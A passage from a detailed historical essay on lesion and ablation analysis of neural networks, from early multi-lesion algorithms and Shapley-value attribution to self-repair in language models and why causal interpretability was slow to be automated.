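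Later studies disagree about whether pruning makes networks easier to interpret. *SPADE* (2023) reports that pruning improves interpretability, and *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) finds that a moderate amount helps but too much makes the learned concepts worse. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) finds opposite relationships between interpretability and accuracy in two families of image networks. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) found no significant relationship between the amount of pruning and an automatic interpretability score. Networks with extremely low accuracy could still score highly, so the score may not measure whether people can understand how a network reaches correct decisions.

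## When did lesion analysis become an algorithm?

Mueller points out that lesioning one part at a time can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose a task needs part C and at least one of parts A and B. Silencing A or B alone does no harm, while silencing C ruins performance. A, B and C therefore score 0, 0 and 1, and someone who trusted these scores would delete both A and B and break the network.

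The remedy is to lesion parts in combination, but this produces a long table of results, and it isn't obvious how to turn the table into a score for each part. In 2000, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin published an algorithm that does this in *Who Does What?*. They wanted a tool for neuroscience, where new techniques such as cooling let experimenters switch brain areas off temporarily, and they expected a lot of data from multiple lesions. They tested the algorithm on artificial networks.

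### Predicting the effect of any lesion

Their Performance Prediction Algorithm describes each experiment by a list m, with a 1 for every intact neuron and a 0 for every lesioned one, and by the network's performance p as a fraction of normal. It looks for a contribution cᵢ for each neuron and a single curve f such that f(m·c) is as close as possible to p. Here m·c is the sum of the contributions of the intact neurons. The contributions add up to 1, ignoring signs, and f can never fall as the sum rises. The algorithm works as follows:

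1. Lesion a sample of different sets of neurons and record the performance after each.
2. Start with random contributions.
3. Hold the contributions fixed and fit f. To do this, plot the performance in each experiment against the sum of the intact neurons' contributions, find the best-fitting curve that never decreases, and smooth it.
4. Hold f fixed and improve the contributions. This amounts to training a network with a single unit, whose inputs are m, whose weights are the contributions and whose activation function is f. Then rescale the contributions so that they add up to 1 again.
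5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error stops falling or a maximum number of rounds is reached.

In the example with A, B and C, contributions of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 fit perfectly if f jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75. A and C together reach 0.75, as do B and C, and both pairs can do the task. A and B together reach only 0.5, as does C alone, and both fail. The algorithm represents redundancy by keeping f flat between 0.75 and 1, so the network can lose either A or B and perform just as well, yet each still gets a positive contribution.

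The researchers first tried the algorithm on a ten-neuron network they had designed to be difficult. It contained redundant neurons, feedback from the output neuron, and a neuron that responded to its inputs only if two others were both on. They measured performance by the activity of neuron 10. The algorithm used 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of intact and lesioned neurons, with either light or very heavy damage.

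Two older methods failed on this network. One scored each neuron by how closely its activity followed performance, and gave a high score to neuron 9, which has no influence on performance. The other, lesioning one neuron at a time, missed the importance of neurons 4 to 6, which are redundant. The new algorithm assessed all of these neurons correctly and also detected the slight effect of the feedback from neuron 10. On a test set of 230 combinations, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.998.

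They then turned to evolved networks. *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* (Ruppin, 2001) describes the type of experiment that produced them. Simulated creatures lived for 150 steps on a grid, with food in one corner and poison everywhere. Each creature was controlled by a small recurrent network, and its fitness was the amount of food it ate minus the amount of poison. The fittest of 100 creatures bred, with random mutations, for up to 30,000 generations. In the successful networks, the researchers found a "command neuron" that switched the creature, as soon as it ate something, from searching for the food zone to foraging in it.

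The algorithm gave the command neuron a high contribution in all three evolved networks that Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested. In two of the networks, the creature's memory relied on feedback from its motor neurons, and these neurons scored well. In the third, which had a position sensor and didn't need the feedback, the motor neurons scored close to zero. The researchers already knew all this from earlier analysis, so these results check the algorithm but add little about the networks. The algorithm's predictions for 100 new combinations of lesions per network are a more independent test, and they correlated with actual performance at 0.9999, 0.992 and 0.997.

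The researchers also used the contributions to measure how localized a function is, which addressed Lashley's old question of whether a function has a location. They defined a task's *localization* as the standard deviation of the contributions divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 if every neuron contributes equally, which is full equipotentiality, and 1 if a single neuron does everything. The evolved networks scored between 0.35 and 0.56. In the example with A, B and C, contributions of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 give a localization of 0.25, while the single-lesion scores of 0, 0 and 1 would give 1. So when neurons are redundant, single lesions can make a function look much more localized than it is.

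Choosing contributions by how well they predict has two problems. First, different contributions can predict equally well. For A, B and C, the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 also fit all eight combinations perfectly, although they rank B above A and the two are interchangeable. Second, sometimes no contributions fit. Suppose a task needs either A and B together or C and D together. The sums for the working pairs, A + B and C + D, would both have to be higher than the sums for the failing pairs, A + C and B + D. That is impossible, because both sets of pairs add up to A + B + C + D. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues acknowledge that some pathological networks would need very large training sets, but in this case even the full table of lesions wouldn't help.

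### Dividing the credit

The next version, functional contribution analysis, still relied on contributions chosen for their predictive power. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003), Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues tested it on the networks of evolved agents and found that it predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than predictions based on single lesions did. They also scored individual connections, which let them identify a network's functional backbone.

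A larger change came with multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA). Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues based it on game theory in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley had asked how the members of a coalition should divide what they earn together. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) explains that a set of lesion experiments has the same structure. The network's parts are the players, and the worth v(S) of a coalition S is the network's performance when the parts in S are intact and all the others are lesioned.

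To find the Shapley value, start with every part lesioned and restore the parts one at a time. Credit each part with the change in performance when it returns, then average over all possible orders. For a part i among n parts,

γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

where R runs over the n! orders and Sᵢ(R) is the set of parts that return before i. Three parts have six orders:

| Order of return | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
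|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

C gets most of the credit because the task is impossible without it. A and B get some because each completes a working set in one of the six orders.

These scores have several desirable properties. Interchangeable parts get equal scores, a part that never makes a difference gets zero, and the scores add up to the performance of the intact network. If we also require that the scores for the sum of two performance measures equal the sum of the scores for each, the Shapley value is the only solution. This removes the ambiguity between A and B in the earlier method. The Shapley value also requires no curve fitting, so it can handle the task that needs either both A and B or both C and D, and it gives each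 part a score of 1/4.

The same table of lesions can also show that A works with B and C with D, which the four equal scores don't reveal. Kaufman and colleagues define the *interaction* of two parts as the Shapley value of the pair, treated as a single part, minus the Shapley value of each part when the other is missing. The interaction is 2/3 for A and B, which are useless without each other. A negative interaction indicates redundancy, as with A and C, which belong to alternative routes and have an interaction of −1/3.

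The drawback is that the number of experiments doubles with every added part. One way around this is to train a statistical model on the available experiments to predict the rest. Kaufman and colleagues did this with published data from experiments that used a laser to destroy pairs of sensory neurons in a roundworm, which covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations. Individual predictions were only moderately accurate, but errors tend to cancel in an average over many combinations, provided they are not systematically too high or too low.

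With an artificial network, it is easier to sample the orders. A program draws a random order, restores the parts one by one and measures performance after each. A single order gives a rough estimate for every part and takes about as many measurements as there are parts. In the example, 1,000 random orders would estimate A's value of 0.167 with a standard error of about 0.012. For a network of 100 parts, 1,000 orders take about 100,000 measurements, which is a lot but feasible.

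Sampling works less well when very many parts share the credit. If the network either succeeds or fails, and restoring a part never does harm, then in each sampled order all the credit goes to the one part whose restoration makes the network succeed. With 10,000 equally important units, 1,000 orders could credit at most 1,000 of them, and the rest would wrongly score zero.

*Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) reports that the method could handle networks of up to 100 elements. Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin, in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, used it to study how evolved agents count. To eat, an agent had to stand still on the food for an exact number of steps. Its network had ten neurons besides the sensory inputs, so the researchers could test every combination of neurons, but they had to sample combinations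 of its 100 internal connections. They lesioned a neuron by making it fire at random at its usual average rate, which disrupts its signal without changing the average input to other neurons.

The longer the creature had to wait, the more evenly the contributions were spread across the neurons. This finding required a comparable score for every neuron, so it would have been hard to get from lesioning neurons one at a time.

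### A network that plays Space Invaders

Much later, *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single and multiple lesions on a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had determined both its connections and its weights. The network had 12 inputs describing two successive frames of the game, and six outputs, one for each possible action. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human, so it had only partly learned the game.

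The researchers silenced every neuron and cut every connection, one at a time, and the results seemed to contradict each other. Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. But silencing neuron 0, which removes all 11 of its connections including that one, had almost no effect.

The explanation is that neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing. One of the inputs, numbered −4, strongly excites it, and the loop back to itself keeps it quiet. If the loop is missing, neuron 0 eventually wins the competition among the outputs and the player freezes. If the input from −4 is missing too, there is nothing to keep quiet and the loop no longer matters. In simplified form, with the rest of the network intact:

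| Input from −4 | Loop | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Cut | Intact | 1 |
| Intact | Cut | 0 |
| Cut | Cut | 1 |

Cutting the input alone has no effect, so it would seem irrelevant in a single-lesion test. Its Shapley value in this table is −1/2, because restoring it before the loop lowers the score by one point and restoring it after the loop doesn't change the score. The loop's value is 1/2. Neuroscientists call this pattern a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second lesion repairs the damage done by the first.

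In the full analysis, with 1,000 sampled orders, MSA ranked neuron 0 as the most important and traced its importance to the loop. It also gave the connection from −4 a clearly negative value. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave biased results. That seems too strong to me as a general conclusion, or at least it assumes that the Shapley value is the right standard.

Silencing neuron 0 in the intact network leaves the score almost unchanged. The Shapley value averages over networks that have also lost other parts, including many that have lost most of them and would never occur in normal use. A single lesion can therefore miss redundancy, while the Shapley value can be high for a neuron the working network could do without.

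### From digit recognition to a language model

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied MSA to much larger networks, but began with small ones that recognise handwritten digits. They trained these with and without *regularization*, a penalty on large weights similar to the weight decay that Hinton used. Regularization made the networks rely on a few neurons. When the researchers removed the 40 highest-scoring of 200 hidden neurons, accuracy fell to chance level in the regularized networks but only to 50% in the others. Removing the other 160 instead made no difference to the regularized networks and slightly harmed the others.

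They also compared each neuron's score with the average size of its weights. Without regularization, the two were almost uncorrelated in networks of up to about 50 hidden neurons, roughly the number needed for the task. This supports Mozer and Smolensky's warning that large weights are a poor guide to importance, though the correlation was high in regularized networks.

The largest model Dixit and colleagues tested was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers contains eight subnetworks called *experts*, and a routing network decides which experts process each piece of text. They scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, on identifying the language of a sentence, and on naming capital cities. The early layers mattered for every task. Among the remaining layers, arithmetic relied mostly on the middle ones, while naming capitals relied on the last ones and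 hardly at all on the middle.

One expert in the first layer stood out. Removing it reduced average accuracy, which was 87.8%, by 16%, whereas removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. The researchers then removed experts in order of their arithmetic scores and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that it normally gets about 65% right:

| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy |
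|---|---|
| The lowest-scoring one | Slight increase |
| The lowest five | Fell by 4% |
| The lowest 70 | Fell by 14% |
| One high-scoring expert | About the same fall as for the lowest 70 |
| The highest 40 | Fell to zero |

The scores came from simple sums but also predicted which experts the model needed for word problems, which is good evidence for the scores. But the analysis could handle a model of this size because it scored very large parts. Each expert has well over 100 million parameters, and scoring 256 of them is closer in scale to the 100-connection problem of 2006 than to scoring every neuron in the model.

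### Backups in language models

Single lesions would be enough for current language models if no component could take over the work of a damaged one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested whether components do this in a model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a player is known for. The model's attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its MLP layers process each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes a score for each possible next word.

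This design allows two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own addition raises the score of the model's preferred word. The researchers measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts and letting the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since a lesion should also disrupt later layers that use the missing information.

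This happened because later layers changed their behaviour. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. Suppose a layer directly adds 5 points to the score. After its removal, a later attention layer adds 2 points more and an MLP layer subtracts 1 point less. The score then falls by only 2 points, so a single lesion understates the layer's direct effect by more than half.

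*Dropout*, a training technique that switches off random units and so encourages a network to develop backups, can't explain the compensation, because this model was trained without it. Compensation also occurs in other models and on text other than factual prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in models of several families and sizes, using text from the models' full training distribution. They found that compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the head's original effect.

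Part of the compensation occurs because the model rescales the running total to a standard size before computing the scores, so removing one contribution can magnify the others. Small sets of neurons account for another part. Compensation therefore need not involve a dedicated spare.

Mueller separates two forms of redundancy that call for different searches. In *overdetermination*, two sufficient causes are active at the same time, like A and B in the first example. In *preemption*, one cause is active and suppresses the other, which takes over only if the first fails. The compensation in language models is preemption. He argues that preemption is easier to find because a researcher can ablate a part already known to matter and look for others that then become important, while overdetermination offers no such starting point.

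Mueller says that single lesions would still find the active cause in a case of preemption, where a backup takes over once that cause is removed. This holds only if the backup is imperfect, because a perfect one would leave the output unchanged, but the backups that Rushing and Nanda found were imperfect. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar effects usually add to one another, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. Single lesions may therefore rarely miss a component entirely in these models, although they will still underestimate the effects of many.

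The Shapley value doesn't distinguish the two forms. In both, the network still works if either part is removed but fails if both are, so the lesion results are identical and the parts get equal scores. To find out which part is responsible for the behavior, a researcher has to look at what each does in the intact network, as McGrath and colleagues did by measuring direct effects.

Mueller suggests building toy networks with known redundancy, using them to develop search methods, and then scaling the methods up. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues had already taken the first two steps in 2000 with their ten-neuron network.

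### Scores without explanations

These algorithms automated measurement and, once someone set a threshold, selection, but they did not automate explanation. The command neuron's high contribution showed that it was important, but the researchers studied when it fired and how the creature behaved to learn that it switches between searching and foraging. In Mixtral, an expert's high score on addition problems shows that the model needs that expert to add, but the score would be the same whether the expert carries digits, recognises numbers or formats the answer.

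Kaufman and colleagues came closer to an explanation with a companion method, the functional influence network. It rewrites the table of lesions as a formula, then drops the terms that matter least. For the task that needs C and at least one of A and B, the full formula is

performance = AC + BC − ABC

where each letter is 1 if the part is intact and 0 if not. Someone reading this can see that there are two routes, that both go through C, and that having both is no better than having one. In a study of DNA repair in yeast, the researchers reduced a formula with 32 possible terms to six, and used it to suggest that an enzyme they had not included was also involved. But the formula describes how the parts combine, and the letters in it could stand for anything.

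Fakhar and Hilgetag describe a study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording that shows how much lesion analysis can miss. Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and recorded which of several video games would still start. Some transistors were essential to only one game, but calling them the transistors for that game would be "grossly misleading", since each performs a simple operation that has nothing to do with games. Disabling transistors in combination would have revealed any redundant ones, but it would still have scored each transistor only by its contribution to starting a game. The results would not have shown, for example, that a transistor helps to add two binary digits.

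## Why was causal analysis not automated as a way of explaining networks?

By 2000, programs could measure how much each unit in a network mattered, alone or in combination, but people still had to work out what the units did. Mueller and colleagues briefly explain why in their history of the field. In the version published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, they write that from the 1980s to the early 2000s, "interest in automated causal methods based on interventions had not yet been established", because networks were often small and simple enough to understand directly.

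Mueller and colleagues begin the same history by saying that causal techniques have existed since the beginning of deep learning, so the sentence doesn't deny that researchers intervened on early networks. Two sentences earlier, they cite Mozer and Smolensky's skeletonization, but only as a way to make a network small enough for a person to understand. Skeletonization ranks units by a derivative, so it wouldn't count as a causal method by their definition. The multi-lesion algorithm of 2000 would count, but its designers meant it for neuroscience and tried it on very small networks.

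The sentence is roughly right, then, about where most researchers' interest lay, but the reason it gives is harder to accept. Mueller and colleagues cite no source for that reason, so it is presumably their own inference.

### Were the networks simple enough to read?

In the strongest version of this account, reading a network and intervening on it are two ways of answering the same question. If a network can be read completely, as the symmetry detector can, a researcher can calculate what any lesion would do and learns nothing more by performing it.

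Other networks were nearly as easy to read. Baron's (1994) survey, *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, describes one that Gorman and Sejnowski trained to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a rock. It had three hidden units, each with alternating bands of positive and negative weights across the sound frequencies. If the signal rose or fell gradually across frequencies, the bands cancelled and the unit stayed off. A sharp peak prevented this cancellation and turned the unit on. The output was "rock" if any hidden unit responded, even weakly, and "cylinder" if all of them stayed off. Another network in the survey chose the opening call in the card game bridge. One of its hidden units tracked how many points the hand was worth, and four others tracked one suit each.

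Networks like the symmetry detector, which had 17 weights and biases, would have frustrated few researchers enough to build a better tool. But NETtalk, only a year later, had 18,629, and its designers could label only a few of its 80 hidden units.

Hinton and Shallice designed a reading network of intermediate size, with about 3,300 connections. Two years after its publication, Plaut and Shallice wrote that there was "little understanding of what underlying principles are responsible" for its success.

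Mozer and Smolensky blamed a network's size for the "big pile of goo" they saw, since its many units and connections obscure its organization. Researchers working on rule extraction made similar complaints. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, reports that critics often faulted networks for being hard to understand. *The truth is in there* (1997) calls the lack of explanations a "recognized impediment" to using networks more widely.

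People who present a solution have a reason to emphasise the problem, so we might discount some of this. But critics of neural networks also complained. *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* objects that a typical model in psychology has dozens or hundreds of units and up to thousands of connections, none of which corresponds to anything known in the domain it models.

Mozer and Smolensky tested relevance only on networks with at most eight hidden units. This is weak evidence that they saw no need for it on larger networks, because researchers need to test a new measure on cases where they already know the right answer. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also started with a small network they had designed themselves.

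Small networks are also easier to intervene on. A researcher can remove each of 80 units in turn far more easily than each of 80,000, and Mueller and colleagues themselves say that toy models allow an exhaustive search. But researchers also have less reason to intervene on a small network, and it isn't obvious which effect should be stronger.

The timing is a bigger problem for the account. If small networks had been holding causal analysis back, it should have taken off once networks became too large to read, but by Mueller and colleagues' own chronology, researchers tried other methods first. In the 2000s they visualized what networks had learned. After 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet made large pre-trained networks common, they used more visualizations and *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. Probing came next, and the first hints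 of the current causal work appeared in 2017 and 2018.

Researchers kept reading networks by hand even after the networks became much larger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes studies from 2014 to 2016 in which researchers inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. The survey calls this work "largely manual". As late as 2020, interpretability in machine learning mostly meant saliency maps for images, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024).

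Mueller and colleagues say that dissatisfaction with probes finally pushed researchers towards interventions. The researchers' complaint was about the quality of evidence, and it could have applied to the cluster analysis of NETtalk in 1987.

### Reasons researchers gave at the time

Researchers rarely explain in print why they didn't do something, so most of the evidence about their motives is indirect. But Mozer and Smolensky said they estimated relevance instead of measuring it because measuring takes more computation. They added that measuring is even harder if the training set keeps changing or the experimenter doesn't know what was in it.

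Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote that their computing resources limited them to small networks. On a VAX 11/780, a minicomputer, their simulator trained a network of 10,000 weights at about two letters a second. They chose a window of seven letters partly because they could train a network with that window in a few days.

But they had enough computing power to remove single units. The network they analysed took about 55 passes through its 1,000 training words to reach 95% accuracy, and each pass included a forward and a backward computation. Removing its 80 hidden units one at a time would have taken 80 passes with only the forward computation. If the backward computation takes about twice as long as the forward one, testing all the units would have taken about half as long as the training.

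Testing combinations of lesions would have taken far longer. Without a shortcut, estimating Shapley values from 1,000 random orders would have taken about 80,000 forward passes, which is nearly 500 times as long as training, or roughly four years on the same machine. Computing time helps to explain why algorithms for multiple lesions came later, but not why Sejnowski and Rosenberg added noise to all of NETtalk's weights and never removed its units one by one.

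A better explanation might be that Sejnowski and Rosenberg believed no single unit was essential. They also applied this idea to brains, suggesting that the detailed wiring of the cortex might not reveal much about what it does. They hoped instead that techniques for finding groups of units in model networks would help neuroscientists find groups of cells.

Mozer and Smolensky describe a similar belief, that a network with more hidden units than it needs will use all of them, as "conventional wisdom". They doubted it because their own networks often performed well enough after losing a unit. But we would expect the same result if Sejnowski and Rosenberg were right, since removing a unit might do little harm either because every unit contributes a little or because some units do nothing.

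Removing each unit and measuring the effect could help to show whether the work is spread evenly or some units are idle. If it is spread evenly, all the effects should be small and similar, and if some units are idle, a few effects should be large and the rest near zero, although redundant units would complicate this. Causal analysis could therefore have tested the belief in distributed representations, so that belief was a poor reason not to try it. At most it was a reason to intervene on groups of units, which a program can do as easily as on single ones.

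### What researchers wanted to explain

The psychologists who lesioned networks wanted to explain people. For Small, lesions were valuable as another way to verify or falsify a model of cognition, and Guest and colleagues still think the approach's strength is what it can reveal about how patients' impairments arise. Plaut and Shallice thought networks suited this purpose because a researcher can remove part of a network without making many theoretical assumptions, and because its performance then declines gradually, leaving a range of partial impairments to study.

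This aim affected what they counted as an explanation. When Plaut and Shallice tried to find out why the earlier reading network had worked, they looked at the decisions that went into it. They sorted these into four groups, covering the task, the arrangement of the units, the training procedure and the testing procedure, and then tried alternatives. They concluded that four properties were responsible:

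- The network used distributed representations of both spelling and meaning.
- It learned by gradient descent.
- Its word meanings were attractors.
- Concrete words had richer meanings than abstract ones.

None of these is a unit or a connection. A ranking of the network's 40 intermediate units would have been useless for their purpose, whereas an explanation in terms of attractors might also apply to a brain.

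Mozer's work after skeletonization fits this pattern. In 1990 he and Marlene Behrmann used a network he had already built for recognising words to model *neglect dyslexia*, in which patients tend to misread one side of a word. Although he had recently helped to invent a way of ranking individual units, Plaut and Shallice report that he and Behrmann disrupted the network's attention mechanism as a whole.

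Engineers did want a program that could explain the networks themselves. *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules* (Andrews and colleagues, 1995) warns that networks might not reach their full potential without some ability to explain themselves. According to Baron, a drawback of networks for real-world applications is that they appear as "black boxes" that cannot explain their decisions.

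Baron's complaint about the sonar and bridge studies is that each depended on knowledge of its subject, so a method that worked for bridge hands would not work for sonar. He wanted something more general, and expert systems offered a model. These programs drew conclusions from stored if-then rules, and the same reasoning procedure worked in any domain once someone had written the rules. Getting the rules from human experts was slow and difficult, so a network that could supply them would be useful even to someone with no interest in how networks work.

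In Stephen Gallant's medical network, which Baron describes, all but a few units represented symptoms, diseases or treatments. Each unit could be true (+1), false (−1) or unknown (0). To justify a conclusion, the system listed the units that supported it, sorted them by the size of their weights, and added them to a rule until their combined weight exceeded that of all the units left out.

For example, suppose four symptoms are present and support a diagnosis with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. The first symptom isn't enough for a rule, because the other three weights also add up to 5. Adding the second gives 8 against 2, so the rule is "if the first two symptoms are present, conclude the disease". Even if the other two symptoms were absent and counted against the diagnosis, the total would still be 8 − 2 = 6.

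Because the rule guarantees the same conclusion whatever happens to the other inputs, it predicts the result of an intervention without anyone having to carry it out. Doctors judged the rules reasonable, although Baron notes that the method could also produce many irrelevant ones. The method worked because nearly every unit had a name before training began. In most networks the hidden units have no names, and an algorithm that ranks these units can't name them.

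Mozer and Smolensky took up this problem in 1991 when they built RuleNet with Clayton McMillan. RuleNet learned rules for rewriting strings of letters. A rule might be "if the first letter is A and the third is G, output the third letter, then the second, then B", which turns AEG into GEB. The network had one part for conditions and another for actions. During training, a step called *projection* forced its weights into values that correspond to valid rules. Baron reports that with projection the network recovered exactly as many rules as the researchers had used to generate the data. It also generalized better than an ordinary network with a hidden layer.

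Mozer and Smolensky had already automated the measurement of units with skeletonization. When they and McMillan wanted a program to find rules, they designed a network whose parts already had the form of rules. Skeletonization could find the most important unit in an ordinary network, but a person still had to recognise what that unit did. I think their choice of design is the best clue that this step was what researchers couldn't yet automate, although they may have had other reasons for it.

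Other researchers translated recurrent networks into *finite-state automata*, which are diagrams of states with rules for moving between them. They trained a network to recognise whether a string of symbols belonged to a simple artificial language, then used a program to extract an automaton that recognised the same strings. Barez and colleagues think this resembles current searches for circuits in language models.

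*Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) reports that most techniques for extracting knowledge from networks had so far focused on rules. Baron's survey covers four approaches: studying internal representations, extracting rules, extracting automata, and *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how the output responds to changes in the input. Removing hidden units is not one of them. Researchers who wanted explanations mostly seem to have regarded lesions as belonging to psychology, and pruning as a way to make networks smaller.

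Rule extraction did not necessarily take effort away from interventions. Its researchers could have used lesions to choose which parts of a network to translate, and the NeuroRule system came close when it deleted connections and checked the accuracy. But rules had an obvious use and a familiar format, which explanations in terms of causally important hidden units lacked. It would also have been hard to tell when a program had found a good explanation of this kind. Even for rules, Baron calls measuring quality difficult.

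### Reasons later writers have suggested

Mueller and colleagues also mention that in the early decades, researchers usually built their own networks for each study and did not share them. After 2012, researchers increasingly studied the same few pre-trained models. This change seems to me more important than the difference in size.

A detailed analysis of a network is much easier to justify when many other people use that network. Sanger, Bullinaria, Craven, and Hassibi and Stork all studied versions of NETtalk, but their networks were trained separately on the same task. Sejnowski and Rosenberg couldn't match units even between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, so Bullinaria would have learned almost nothing about his own network from a discovery about one unit in the original.

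Similarly, writing general software for interventions is worth the effort only if there are many analyses to run. Mueller and colleagues describe recent libraries such as TransformerLens, which provides the same commands for intervening on many language models. A researcher in 1990 who planned a single analysis of one network had less reason to write such software.

Still, the lack of shared models can't be the whole explanation. Shared models made automation worth the effort, but researchers also had to want causal evidence. Psychologists sometimes reused networks. Patterson, Seidenberg and McClelland studied a different reading disorder by damaging a model of word pronunciation that two of them had published a year earlier, and Mozer and Behrmann also worked with an existing model. Reuse didn't lead either group to automate the search for important units. After AlexNet gave researchers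 a large shared network, about five years passed before causal methods began to spread.

Another possible reason is that nobody had yet defined an indirect effect mathematically. Lewis's 1973 theory, which he extended to chains of causes in 1986, doesn't measure the size of an effect. In 2000 he revised it to include influence on how and when an event occurs. According to Mueller and colleagues, the definitions of direct and indirect effects that interpretability researchers use come from Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001. In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied Pearl's framework to language models and systematically computed the indirect effects of individual neurons and attention heads.

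The framework added a measure, the indirect effect, that can isolate a particular difference between two inputs, such as "nurse" and "man", whereas relevance covers a whole training set. This is closer to an explanation because the choice of inputs suggests what the unit might represent.

But the lack of this theory doesn't seem to have held anyone back. Mozer and Smolensky defined relevance in one line and called it "straightforward". Their relevance is already an indirect effect, apart from its sign. The theory was available for 19 years before Vig and colleagues applied it, and by then other researchers had started to intervene on neurons without it. In 2017, for instance, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky forced individual neurons on or off in *word embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words.

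Theory came after practice for lesions as well. Psychologists had been lesioning networks for decades when Geiger and colleagues showed in 2023 how to treat an ablation as a special case of their mathematical framework. This requires only a simplified model of the network with three variables, in which the output depends on the input and on a two-valued variable that stands for the ablated parts. A lesion by itself can support the claim that a part is involved in a behaviour, but it can't explain what the part computes, because a variable with two values can't describe that.

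Another reason to be careful with all these explanations is that they assume early researchers had our question in mind. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn on "the temptation to write history backward". Kuhn argued that textbooks portray earlier scientists as if they had worked on the same problems as their successors.

Olazaran interviewed neural network researchers in 1989 and wrote a history of the dispute over whether neural networks were worth studying at all. The dispute had ended in the late 1960s with a defeat for neural networks, and it reopened in the late 1980s. None of his chapter headings concerns working out what a trained network does. Olazaran does not argue this, but I infer from his history that a few hidden units with recognisable meanings could serve as evidence during the dispute that a network had learned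 something sensible, and that a full account of its workings would have added little.

Barez and colleagues agree that early work did not make interpretability a distinct area of research. Their history includes Hinton's family trees and Elman's recurrent networks but leaves out lesion studies and skeletonization. Neither they nor Mueller and colleagues quote any early researcher on why causal methods did not catch on.

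### What was missing, and until when

Automated measurement was common by the early 1990s. For example, Plaut and Shallice's program ran thousands of trials for each place they damaged in a network. Automated selection existed from 1988 for people who wanted smaller networks, and from 2000 for people who wanted to locate functions in simulated nervous systems. Engineers who needed to justify a network's decisions could also get automated explanations in the form of rules and automata.

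Nobody had a general method that intervened on a network's hidden parts, found the ones responsible for a behaviour, and identified what they computed. I don't think this was mainly because networks were small. The researchers who could measure causal importance mostly used it for other purposes, and rules were a more useful format for those who wanted explanations. A finding about one hidden unit was also rarely of much use outside the network it came from.

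Automated causal measurement became a standard tool for explaining networks only after Vig and colleagues' work in 2020. Around 2023, methods such as ACDC automated the selection of whole circuits, though automated explanation is still incomplete. ACDC finds the components that affect the output, then the components that affect those, and so on.

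## What do researchers intervene on now that they did not then?

Early researchers removed units and connections, either one at a time or in large groups. Researchers still do this, but they now also intervene on attention heads, on directions that run across many neurons, and on components of the weight matrices. Early networks had no attention heads. They had the other two, but researchers rarely intervened on them.

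### From probes back to interventions

Researchers returned to interventions partly because they were dissatisfied with probes. A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, and Vig and colleagues add that it is hard to separate what the network learned from what the probe learned during training. They also cite a 2019 experiment in which classifiers meant to detect bias in a network's representations picked up spurious correlations and failed on new data.

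We may learn little from a successful probe, as image generators show. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied networks that turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture, such as one of a church. Each layer works only from the activations of the layer before. If the finished picture has a tree in it, the activations in every layer must contain that information, and a good enough probe would find it in any layer. So the researchers asked how the network encodes the tree and which units cause it to appear.

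In the same year, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to intervene on a recurrent language model. They trained the probe on the model's hidden state, used the probe's gradient to shift that state, and measured how the shift affected subject-verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are".

### Neurons, attention heads and layers

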